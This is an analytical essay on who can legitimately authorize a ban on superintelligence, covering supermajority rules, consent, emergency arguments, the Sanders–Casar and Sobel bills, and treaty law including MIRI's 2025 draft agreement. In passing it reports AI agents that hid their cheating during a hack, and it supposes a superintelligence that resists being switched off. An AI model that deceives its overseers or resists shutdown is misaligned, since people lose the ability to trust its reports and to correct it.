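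The best rule for her is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs, which need not be a simple majority. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, Buchanan and Tullock say in their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, she should always want unanimity. They also think she will want something close to unanimity for decisions that restrict people's established rights, because those can hurt her badly. Their example is a zoning board that may need nearly all the neighbours to agree before it changes how an owner can use a piece of land. A researcher whose career the ban would end could reasonably ask for similar protection.

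But their method also counts what people suffer if the state does nothing. She compares what she would lose through collective action with what she would lose if the matter were left to private decisions, and she rejects collective action only under voting rules that would make her lose more. If companies might kill her by building superintelligence, her expected loss from leaving it to them is extremely large, and she would accept a ban by a much smaller majority. Rae similarly objected that unanimity protects people best only if getting an unwanted policy is far worse for them than missing one they need.

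A better argument for supermajorities is that some mistakes last longer than others. Michael Rappaport, a law professor, argues in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* that constitutional provisions need to be better than ordinary laws because they are harder to repeal, and that a supermajority helps ensure this. He concedes that such a rule breaks May's neutrality condition, but thinks this shows only that the rule needs a justification. He gives the example of people who tend to overeat, who sensibly make it harder for themselves to decide to eat.

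The argument that lasting decisions need large majorities works for an entrenched ban. It is much weaker for a ban that an ordinary majority can repeal, because a mistaken ban then lasts only until a majority notices the mistake. The argument also applies to building superintelligence. If a superintelligence could resist being switched off, no majority could reverse the decision to build it. Anyone who accepts the argument, including opponents of a ban, should therefore want a large majority before a company builds one.

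If repealing an entrenched ban would take a two-thirds majority, adopting it should take at least two thirds of the vote as well. In 1992 Israel's parliament, which has 120 members, passed a basic law on freedom of occupation by 23 votes to none, and the law required 61 votes to amend it. It seems unfair for a small group to demand of its successors a majority that it could not reach itself.

### The case against a supermajority

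McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, disputes a common argument for supermajorities, that they protect minorities. He argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority best, because it makes an unfavourable outcome easiest to overturn. Suppose that on an eight-member committee, three members want a permanent ban, three want a ten-year pause, and two want a ban with an exemption for medicine. If five votes are enough, any two groups can pass a compromise, so both of the larger groups have a reason to bargain with the two members who want the exemption. If six votes are needed, the larger groups can win only with each other, and the other two members have no bargaining power.

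The example depends on having at least three options. In a single yes-or-no vote, a higher threshold protects only the minority that prefers the current law. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt observe in *When Should the Majority Rule?* that supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights. A 60% threshold for a ban would protect AI companies, and patients hoping for a cure, against people who want to stop development, but it would not protect a minority who fear that the companies will kill them.

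Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, objects that supermajority rules fail to treat citizens with equal respect, because they give more weight to some people's judgements than to others'. Under a 60% threshold, 41 votes against a change can block 59 votes for it. In a 2005 referendum in British Columbia, a new electoral system won 57.7% of the vote but was not adopted, because the government had set the threshold at 60%.

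Schwartzberg accepts the bias in a few cases, such as jury trials, where there are moral reasons to prefer one kind of mistake to the other. That exception does little to settle whether a ban on superintelligence should need a supermajority, because supporters and opponents disagree about which mistake is worse. She also thinks majorities can do harm, and one of her examples is California's 2008 vote to end same-sex marriage, which passed with 52.3%. She favours institutions that give people time to deliberate before a majority decides, rather than higher thresholds.

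A high threshold can also change the content of a ban. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (Gilbert, 2017) argues that the harder a law is to change, the smaller the changes that pass. If a broad ban needs the support of 60% of legislators and has 55%, its sponsors have to narrow it until another 5% agree, perhaps by exempting military research. A threshold meant to ensure wide agreement could therefore produce a ban that is acceptable to many people but prevents very little.

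### When neither side has 60%

Suppose two countries each require 60% of voters to enact a ban and 60% to repeal one. One country starts with a ban and the other without. Their voters hold the same opinions throughout, and both vote every five years.

| Year | Support for a ban | Country that starts without one | Country that starts with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | No ban | Ban |
| 5 | 58% | No ban | Ban |
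| 10 | 61% | Ban | Ban |
| 15 | 52% | Ban | Ban |
| 20 | 41% | Ban | Ban |
| 25 | 39% | No ban | No ban |

In years 0 and 5, the countries have the same opinions and the same voting rule but opposite laws. In the country that started without a ban, 58% of voters want one in year 5 and do not get it. By year 20 that country has a ban, and it keeps the ban even though only 41% of voters want it. Whichever law is in force stays in force as long as support for a ban is between 40% and 60%.

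If no option reaches the required majority, the law already in force stands, since in practice companies either may build superintelligence or may not. The rule therefore favors existing law, which breaks May's condition of neutrality. If we called the result a tie, the rule would instead break his condition of positive responsiveness, because extra votes that still fell short of the required majority would not break the tie.

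Under a simple majority rule, the default (what is allowed without a decision) settles the outcome only in an exact tie, but it still determines what companies may do before anyone votes. Someone therefore has to set the default whether the vote requires a simple majority or a supermajority.

### Freedom to build, or consent first

One view is that companies may build superintelligence until a mandate takes that freedom away. Most legal systems let people do whatever no law forbids, and the French Declaration of the Rights of Man made this a principle in 1789. A government needs authority to coerce people, but not to leave them alone. This default is also practical, because nobody can hold a vote on every experiment, and people asked to vote on an unfamiliar technology may reject it before they learn what it is good for.

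John Stuart Mill put the burden of proof on those who would restrict liberty, but he also held that society may restrict conduct that harms others. Supporters of a ban say that building superintelligence is such conduct.

This default could also change the world a great deal, because companies will carry on building more powerful systems if the law stays the same. In *AGI and Democracy*, an essay from early 2024, Lazar and Pascal warn that societies are already making this choice passively. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. That is a lower bar than superintelligence.

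Lazar and Pascal want a democratic "greenlight" before anyone builds such a system, not just rules about how to build it. A few people at a few companies are now making a decision that would transform everyone's life, and a board of directors cannot represent everyone. They argue that it isn't enough for companies to ask the public for its views, because the companies still decide which questions to ask. They add that even a safe system would threaten democracy, because people might gradually hand their decisions over to it if it governed better than they do.

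This is persuasive as a description of who holds power, but the size of the change is not enough by itself to require a vote. The printing press and the contraceptive pill transformed societies, and few people think their inventors should have had to win a referendum first. Superintelligence is different because it might kill people who never agreed to take that risk.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has written most directly about this. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from the claim that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it. The right cannot be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car. He proposes that one person may expose another to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other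 but all benefit from the roads.

Building superintelligence seems unlikely to meet that standard at present. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), Hansson distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide. Superintelligence exposes everyone, while the people deciding are those who stand to make the most money. Companies could reply that everyone would benefit from new medicines. The arrangement might then be to the advantage of a patient with no other hope, but a healthy 20-year-old has less to gain and cannot opt out.

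The petition *We Did Not Consent* (St Haus, 2025) calls for a halt to AGI until humanity agrees. But *Informed Consent Out of Context* (Hansson, 2006) argues that the medical idea of informed consent does not transfer to technologies that affect whole populations, because it gives each person a veto. If everyone could veto both building superintelligence and banning it, nobody could do either, yet one of the two has to happen. So requiring consent first makes sense only if "consent" means authorization by a vote, in which some people lose.

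A ban also imposes losses on people without their consent. A government that bans superintelligence stops others from trying to help the woman with two years to live, which goes further than declining to help her. Someone who holds back a rescuer needs a good reason, even if the rescue would probably fail.

People do not need proof of a danger before they may refuse to be exposed to it, which seems to favour the consent-first view. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines that he has checked a revolver and found it empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he may reasonably say no. When the stakes are high, people are right to take seriously a possibility they would otherwise ignore. The comparison is not quite fair to opponents of a ban, because nobody loses anything if the trigger is not pulled. But it does show that companies cannot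 defend the freedom default merely by pointing out that nobody has proved the danger.

Freedom is still the better default for most research, but it seems more reasonable to require authorization first for the few technologies that might kill people who have not agreed to the risk, and whose effects no later vote could undo. This supports stopping development until people have had a chance to decide, but not a permanent ban, because a default applies only until a decision is made.

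The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that stays until there is scientific consensus and strong public buy-in, so an even split or widespread indifference would keep it in place. If "strong" means 60%, the ban would survive even if 59% of the public wanted to lift it. The statement sets no threshold for imposing the ban. It therefore favours the ban's supporters more than the rule in the two countries above, which required 60% in both directions. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be irreversible could defend this imbalance for a short period, but the longer the ban lasts, the more it matters that no vote was required to impose it.

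### The emergency argument

Some supporters may reply that there is no time for any of this:

1. Superintelligence is a grave danger.
2. A vote would take too long.
3. When a danger is grave and a vote would take too long, a government may act without one.
4. So a government may ban superintelligence without a vote.

The first premise can be true even if the danger is uncertain, since even a 1% chance that everyone dies is grave. Experts disagree about how large the chance is. But opponents of a ban can use the same form of argument. About 60 million people die every year, and someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases can argue that delay is a grave danger, that a vote would take too long, and that companies may therefore build it without a vote. Supporters of a ban can answer that a ban is easier to reverse than a superintelligence. That is a good answer, but it is a reason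 to prefer a short ban to a permanent one.

Whether a vote would take too long depends on the kind of vote. A worldwide referendum might take years to organize. Legislatures can move much faster. In March 2020, for example, the UK parliament passed its main emergency law on the coronavirus within a week. Urgency might therefore excuse a government for not holding a referendum, but rarely for bypassing its own legislature.

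Others may think that no special vote is necessary. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, as they did with chemical weapons, and that superintelligence meets any reasonable standard for using that power. This shows at most that a ban could be legally valid, not that voters have authorized it.

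Theories of legitimacy disagree about the third premise. The philosopher Richard Arneson is an instrumentalist about democracy. He holds that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that democracy is justified only if it produces better results over time than the alternatives. An instrumentalist could accept a ban without a vote if it saved enough lives. But governments will also declare emergencies that turn out not to be real, and a rule that lets them skip the vote would apply then too. So even an instrumentalist has to ask whether the rule does more good than harm across all the cases in which governments would use it.

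The argument does better on Raz's account, according to which the doctor on the stranded ferry could give binding orders. Each AI company may have good reason to stop if the others stop, but little reason to stop alone. All of them would avoid catastrophe more reliably by obeying a ban than by following their own judgement, and Raz does not require a vote for such a ban to be binding. But this argument works only if the danger is real, and a government that is sincerely mistaken about the danger may lack the authority it claims. Two people who disagree about the danger therefore cannot use Raz's test to settle whether they have to obey.

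In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund wants a justification that does not depend on one side being right. He holds that nobody may coerce others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy or vicious views do not qualify, but those that do can still differ widely. He especially distrusts the step from "I know better" to "I am in charge", because even when some people do know better, qualified people can disagree about who they are.

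Estlund does allow authority without agreement in some emergencies. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells the passengers to help the injured. The passengers have to obey even if they refuse to accept her authority, because that refusal would be wrong. But all of them can see the wreckage, whereas many reasonable people deny that superintelligence is an emergency. So a government can't satisfy Estlund by announcing that superintelligence will kill everyone. It might do better to argue more modestly that people disagree about whether the technology could kill them, and that development should wait until they have voted. The woman with two years to live could still object, but a shorter wait would weaken her objection.

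Even if all three premises are true, they do not support a permanent ban. The second premise is that a vote would come too late. If organizing a vote takes a year, that premise holds only for that year, even if the danger is just as grave afterward.

### Temporary bans and renewal votes

A possible compromise is for a simple majority in the legislature to adopt a ban that expires after two years unless a further vote before then keeps it in force. In one version, a successful vote ratifies the ban and makes it permanent. In another, each successful vote only renews the ban for a further period.

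Ratification gives people time to deliberate, as Schwartzberg wants, and reduces the influence of a brief panic. A simple majority seems enough to ratify a ban that a later simple majority can repeal, but an entrenched ban, which takes a larger majority to repeal, should need at least that majority to ratify.

The temporary ban may affect the later vote. After two years, laboratories will have dismissed staff and investors will have moved their money, so fewer people will have a reason to campaign against the ban. But two years without a disaster may persuade voters that the danger was imaginary. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

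Renewal votes deal better with people who had no part in the original decision, since nobody has to live under the ban for long before getting a vote on it. Switzerland did something similar with genetically modified crops. In 2005 about 56% of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing them, and parliament has repeatedly extended it. But a renewal counts as fresh authorization only if somebody could realistically refuse it, and renewal can become a formality. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and US presidents have renewed it every year since, without needing a vote in Congress.

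Supporters of a ban have a more serious objection, which is that they would have to win every vote if companies could build a superintelligence between a lost vote and the next one. Suppose a ban comes up for renewal every four years and has a 90% chance of passing each time, independently of the other votes. The chance that it survives ten votes over 40 years is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%. Even with a 99% chance each time, it has roughly a 10% chance of ending in that period.

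Legislators can reduce this problem without entrenching the ban. A lost renewal vote could start a one-year notice period that ends with a second vote, so that a brief loss of support could not end the ban. They also have to decide what happens if no vote takes place. If the ban lapses by default, opponents can end it by keeping the vote off the agenda, and if it continues by default, supporters can preserve it in the same way. Requiring a vote on a fixed date, with a simple majority deciding whether to continue or end the ban, would mean that the default rarely applies.

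A ban of this kind would have an end date, but it could last indefinitely if each new electorate kept renewing it. For most of the time since 1689, Britain has kept its army under laws that parliament has to renew, at first every year and now with a new act every five years, and the army is still generally seen as permanent. Campaigners who reject the need for renewal want the ban on superintelligence to continue even when most people no longer support it, and a simple majority today cannot authorize that.

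## What a national legislature can authorize

A legislature is the usual source of authority for a ban. Voters elect its members, the members vote on a specific text, and voters can replace them if they dislike the result. The US Congress and the UK Parliament both have bills before them that would ban superintelligence with no end date.

### The American bill

Sanders's Senate bill is S. 5493, and Casar's companion House bill is H.R. 10538. Their 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The legislation would bar anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's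 Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The bill also bans some less capable systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. The ban could cover existing systems, depending on how officials interpret deception. For example, Axios reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating when they hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

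The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Afterwards, they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment.

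People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could lose their authorization to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements abroad, coordinate with allies, and use export controls.

Both bills are still in committee, the Senate bill in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both lapse at noon on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

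### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill does not compare AI with humans.

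Anyone who intentionally develops such a system, or recklessly risks developing one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intended benefits "of any kind" would not be a defence for a developer who acted intentionally, even a laboratory that built a superintelligence to cure the woman with two years to live.

ControlAI also wants to stop work that leads towards superintelligence. The draft names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Deliberately making an AI system materially better at any of these, or working on automating AI research, counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries the same life sentence. Government-designated suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers. The Home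 Secretary could order a developer to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons noted, because they get little parliamentary time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support this one but is exploring narrower measures on national security. The bill lapses when the parliamentary session ends. The government chooses that date, usually about a year after the session begins.

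### Support for one ban is not support for another

Politicians have also described the target in other ways. Casar said in a television interview, excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, that he wanted to ban AI so powerful that humans cannot control it or turn it off. Sobel had earlier backed an amendment about AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", as quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

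These definitions cover different systems. Suppose one AI system, the Scholar, outperforms human experts in most fields, including medicine and physics, but is poor at hacking and persuasion. It shuts down whenever someone tells it to. Another, the Jammer, can disable the British police radio network but is useless at everything else. It also shuts down when told.

| Definition | The Scholar | The Jammer |
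|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not covered | Not covered |
| US bill, 23 September release | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Casar on television | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sobel's earlier amendment | Not covered | Not covered |
| UK bill | Probably not covered | Probably covered |

Every row would cover a system that beat everyone at everything and could resist the British and American armies. But people who agree with Casar's description on television have not agreed to ban the Scholar. They may have decided that we lose little by giving up uncontrollable AI because nobody could use it safely. That reason does not apply to the Scholar, which is controllable and might cure diseases. A broader ban prevents more harm but also gives up more benefits, so somebody has to weigh the two again before authorizing it.

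The United States made the mistake of not defining "intoxicating liquors" in the 1919 constitutional amendment that banned them. Some of the amendment's supporters expected to go on drinking beer and light wine, but Congress then passed the Volstead Act, which applied the ban to drinks with as little as half a percent of alcohol.

Supporters of the bills can reply that whoever authorizes a ban also authorizes the means of making it work. If governments wait until someone has built a superintelligence, they may be too late to stop it, so they have to ban precursors. This argument is fair for measures such as inspections, without which a ban would achieve nothing. It is less convincing as a reason to ban automated AI research, which could be valuable in its own right. Many people who want to ban superintelligence have probably never thought about such research.

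A legislature can deal with this problem better than a petition or slogan, because members vote on each clause and can remove the ones they dislike. But it is risky to assume that everyone who supports regulation in general will vote for a specific bill. Sobel writes that he has joined over 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A member could sincerely support that call and still vote against life sentences for improving a hacking tool.

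Even a vote on the text would leave some of the ban undecided. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could add new precursor skills by regulation, without a new Act, if both Houses approved. Members who vote for the bill would therefore also be authorizing later decisions about what the ban covers. Such powers are common in technical law, but they make it important for Parliament to have a real debate on each addition.

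### The government's answer in the Lords

In the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). Several peers wanted one. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission. Lord Markham, another Conservative, was more worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if only the West stopped.

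Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She said that existing regulators deal with most AI at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 models. She said the government was prepared to take further action, but that she could not speculate about new laws before they were announced to Parliament. She ended by arguing that Britain's resilience depends on being competitive in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had argued earlier in the debate that regulating how people use AI cannot work once a system is beyond anyone's control.

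The debate ended without a vote, and voters do not elect peers, so it gave nobody a mandate. But it made a minister explain the government's position in public, and Hunt offered a useful precedent. In the 1980s, a committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos older than 14 days, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, without a referendum and before the banned experiments were possible. A national legislature can therefore ban research in advance, at least in its own country.

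### Beyond the border

British lawyers traditionally hold that Parliament can make any law about any place. Ivor Jennings, a constitutional lawyer, gave the example of a law banning smoking in the streets of Paris. British courts would have to treat the law as valid, but Parisians would carry on smoking, and few people would think Parliament had any right to stop them.

ControlAI's draft is much more modest. It applies only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. An executive in California who directed such work in London could be guilty, but work done entirely abroad is not an offence. Even if every British laboratory obeyed, a company could still build the same system in Texas.

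The British draft and the American bill both require their governments to seek a worldwide ban. The British draft requires the Home Secretary to pursue an international agreement and to hold at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year. The agreement should let its members take measures that "induce" other states to join. The American bill includes export controls, which could stop a company abroad from buying the chips it needs even if its own government permits the work.

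Parliament can authorize British ministers to negotiate, and Congress can restrict what American companies sell. But neither can consent on behalf of people elsewhere, who also have a claim to a say. In his release announcing the bill, Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future, but Congress represents only Americans.

### After the next election

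A later legislature can repeal either ban. In Britain this follows from the doctrine that Parliament cannot bind its successors. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), landowners relied on a 1919 Act that declared inconsistent provisions in other laws to have no effect. A later Act set different compensation rules, and the Court of Appeal applied those instead.

In 2019 the UK Parliament easily avoided a threshold that it had set itself. A 2011 law required the votes of two thirds of all MPs, or 434, to call an early election. On 28 October the government won a vote to hold one by 299 to 70, which was not enough. The next day MPs passed a bill setting the election date, which needed only an ordinary majority.

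Some constitutional lawyers think Parliament can at least bind itself on procedure, for example by requiring a referendum before it repeals a particular law. Courts have not settled whether such a requirement would be binding. Even if it were, Parliament might avoid it by repealing the requirement first, unless that repeal also needed a referendum.

In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of the next to pass general laws. In practice, though, repeal is harder there because the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree, and most bills have long needed 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The same requirements make a ban harder to pass. Congress could still weaken the ban without repealing it by refusing to fund the new department, and a president could do so by appointing someone who interprets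 "most domains" very narrowly.

Campaigners who want a ban that is harder to repeal than an ordinary law have to amend the Constitution. Three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment, so any 13 states can block one or block its later repeal, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population. Congress already bans drugs nationwide by ordinary law, so it could probably ban superintelligence without an amendment. The main reason to seek an amendment would be to make repeal difficult, which is why it needs a stronger mandate than Sanders and Casar's bill does.

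### The Senate and treaties

Congress can tell the president to seek a treaty, but it cannot negotiate one itself. If the president agrees on a treaty, the Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. With all 100 voting, 34 can defeat it, and the House has no vote.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. Two years later it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. A treaty on superintelligence would need both Republican and Democratic votes unless one party had an unusually large majority.

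Presidents sometimes avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses to approve an agreement as an ordinary law. The Senate passed the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993 with 61 votes, too few for a treaty. Supporters of a ban might prefer this route, which has some democratic appeal because the House takes part. But choosing it because the Senate would otherwise refuse looks like changing the rules to get the desired result, and opponents would reasonably object to adopting a permanent ban that way.

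Senate consent does not make a treaty permanent. The Senate approved a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without a Senate vote. A later Congress can also pass a law that conflicts with a treaty, and American courts will apply whichever is more recent.

### Whether the midterms gave a mandate

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had co-sponsored the House bill, then called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". If the party adopts the ban, voters might seem to have authorized it by electing the party.

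The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against this kind of inference in his 1990 essay *Myth of the Presidential Mandate*. Ronald Reagan won just over half of the popular vote in 1980, and his supporters claimed a mandate for his policies. Dahl replied that the result showed only that more people had voted for Reagan than for anyone else. Voters choose candidates for many reasons, and a vote total does not show which ones mattered.

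A party can even win when each of its policies is opposed by most voters. Suppose 100 people vote, and the winning party promises to ban superintelligence, raise pensions and build a high-speed railway. Twenty voters want only the ban, 20 want only the pensions and 20 want only the railway. Each of these voters dislikes the other two policies but cares most about the one they want, so they all vote for the party. The other 40 oppose all three policies. The party wins by 60 votes to 40, although 80 voters oppose the ban and 80 oppose each of the other policies. Dahl made a similar point in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956).

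The midterms are weaker evidence of a mandate than the elections Dahl discussed. Americans voted in hundreds of separate contests, and only about a third of the Senate was up for election. The bill was 41 days old on election day. Some voters rejected local data centres on the same day, but those votes were mostly about electricity bills and noise. Ansari was still urging her party to prioritise the ban after the election, which suggests that it had not been central to the campaign.

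An election could be better evidence if the main parties had taken opposite sides on a ban, voters had known this, and many had voted because of it. Even then, it would be hard to separate voters' views on the ban from their views on everything else the winning party stood for.

In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that the government should keep that promise by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. Manifesto promises do carry some weight in Britain, where by convention the House of Lords does not block a bill that fulfils one made by the governing party. But Labour promised to regulate these companies, not to forbid what they are trying to build, and only about a third of voters chose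 the party.

### Representatives and their own judgement

Congress or Parliament may still have the right to pass a ban. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. On this view, an election authorizes representatives to make decisions that voters have not approved in advance. Legislatures could hardly work otherwise, because wars, epidemics and new technologies can require decisions between elections. The voters of November 2026 may have given no specific mandate for a ban, but they elected people with the authority to consider one.

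Dahl's argument counts against politicians who say that voters have already decided the question and Congress should therefore stop debating, but a legislator can still support a ban because she has read the evidence, thinks a ban is right, and will defend her vote at the next election. A senator who opposes the ban is equally free to vote on his own judgment, and his party's election loss alone does not mean he is defying the people.

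Britain's Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder even though polls showed that most people wanted to keep hanging. Sydney Silverman, a backbench Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill, the government gave it parliamentary time, and MPs voted according to conscience. The 1965 Act suspended the death penalty for murder for five years, after which it would return unless both Houses voted otherwise. In December 1969, both Houses voted to make abolition permanent.

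A ban on superintelligence could follow a similar course, but Burke's argument depends on voters being able to judge the results and choose different representatives. That is harder when nobody can see the disaster a ban may have prevented or the cures it may have delayed. It is much harder if legislators use their temporary authority to pass a ban their successors cannot repeal. The abolition of the death penalty was never protected from repeal in that way. MPs proposed bringing hanging back several times between the 1970s and the 1990s, and the House of Commons refused each time.

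## What treaties and international bodies can authorize

Congress and Parliament can ban superintelligence only at home, so people who want a worldwide ban usually propose a treaty. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, which wrote the British bill, calls for one in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Even if he is right, only governments can accept a treaty, and many of them do not answer to their people.

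### How a treaty comes to bind a country

Most of the rules for making treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Governments first negotiate a text and adopt it, which at a large conference normally takes two thirds of those voting. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any government. Then a minister or diplomat signs. A government that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty does not have to carry it out, but must not defeat its purpose.

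A government ratifies a treaty by formally telling the other parties that it accepts the obligations. Many governments need approval at home first, such as a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. In Britain, the government lays the treaty before Parliament and may ratify it after 21 sitting days if neither House votes against ratification. The Commons can block ratification by voting against it repeatedly. But if nobody forces a vote, the government could accept a permanent ban without any MP having voted for it. Parliament would still have to pass a law before the ban applied to British companies.

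The treaty then has to enter into force, usually once a certain number of countries have ratified it. More than 170 countries have ratified the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but it has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed only 50 ratifications and has been in force since 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The drafters of a treaty on superintelligence would face the same choice. Requiring American and Chinese ratification would let either country block the treaty, but without that requirement it may enter into force without applying to the companies that matter most.

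Under the principle of state consent, a treaty binds only the states that accept it. If 192 of the 193 members of the United Nations ratify a ban, the remaining state can lawfully ignore it. Customary law is a partial exception, because a rule that nearly all states follow as a matter of legal duty can come to bind states that never signed a treaty. But custom usually takes years to form, and a state that objects persistently from the start is generally exempt.

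### The draft agreement of 2025

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a detailed draft of such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive abilities so far beyond ours that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

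The limits depend on computing power. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill and slightly less than some companies were using in 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. A university in Brazil, for example, would need both countries' permission for a run of this size, even though Brazil had joined as a sovereign state. Smaller runs would need no approval.

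Scher and colleagues think the United States and China have to join first, because no agreement would work without both. They expect nearly all other countries to follow, partly because those countries will come to understand the danger and partly because members will offer them security and access to computing power. They suggest economic sanctions against countries that still don't join.

These two countries would also be the first members of an Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. The Council may admit other countries later. Amendments take effect as soon as the Council's members agree. Everyone else can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council does not have to adopt their recommendations.

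The Vienna Convention's default rule is that an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Treaties can set a different rule. An amendment to the UN Charter, for example, binds every member once two thirds of them ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. A country that joins MIRI's draft treaty consents to the present ban and any later version that the United States and China agree on. A parliament that approves the ban as written has not authorized future amendments.

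Members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and they would need the technical body's authorization to sell them other advanced chips, of the kind in ordinary phones and laptops. If there were credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the agreement was working towards superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the facility. Force would be a last resort, and the Council would review each case. MIRI's *Summary* describes such operations as narrow and targeted.

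This part of the draft is hard to defend because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Members may promise not to retaliate against each other, but they cannot give up the rights of a country that never joined. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and most lawyers read self-defence as a response to an armed attack that has happened or is about to. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger justify acting earlier. That may be a good moral argument if the danger is real, but an agreement among members does not make earlier action lawful against non-members.

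The agreement has "unlimited duration", though its drafters intend it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and leave the details open. Any member may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters.

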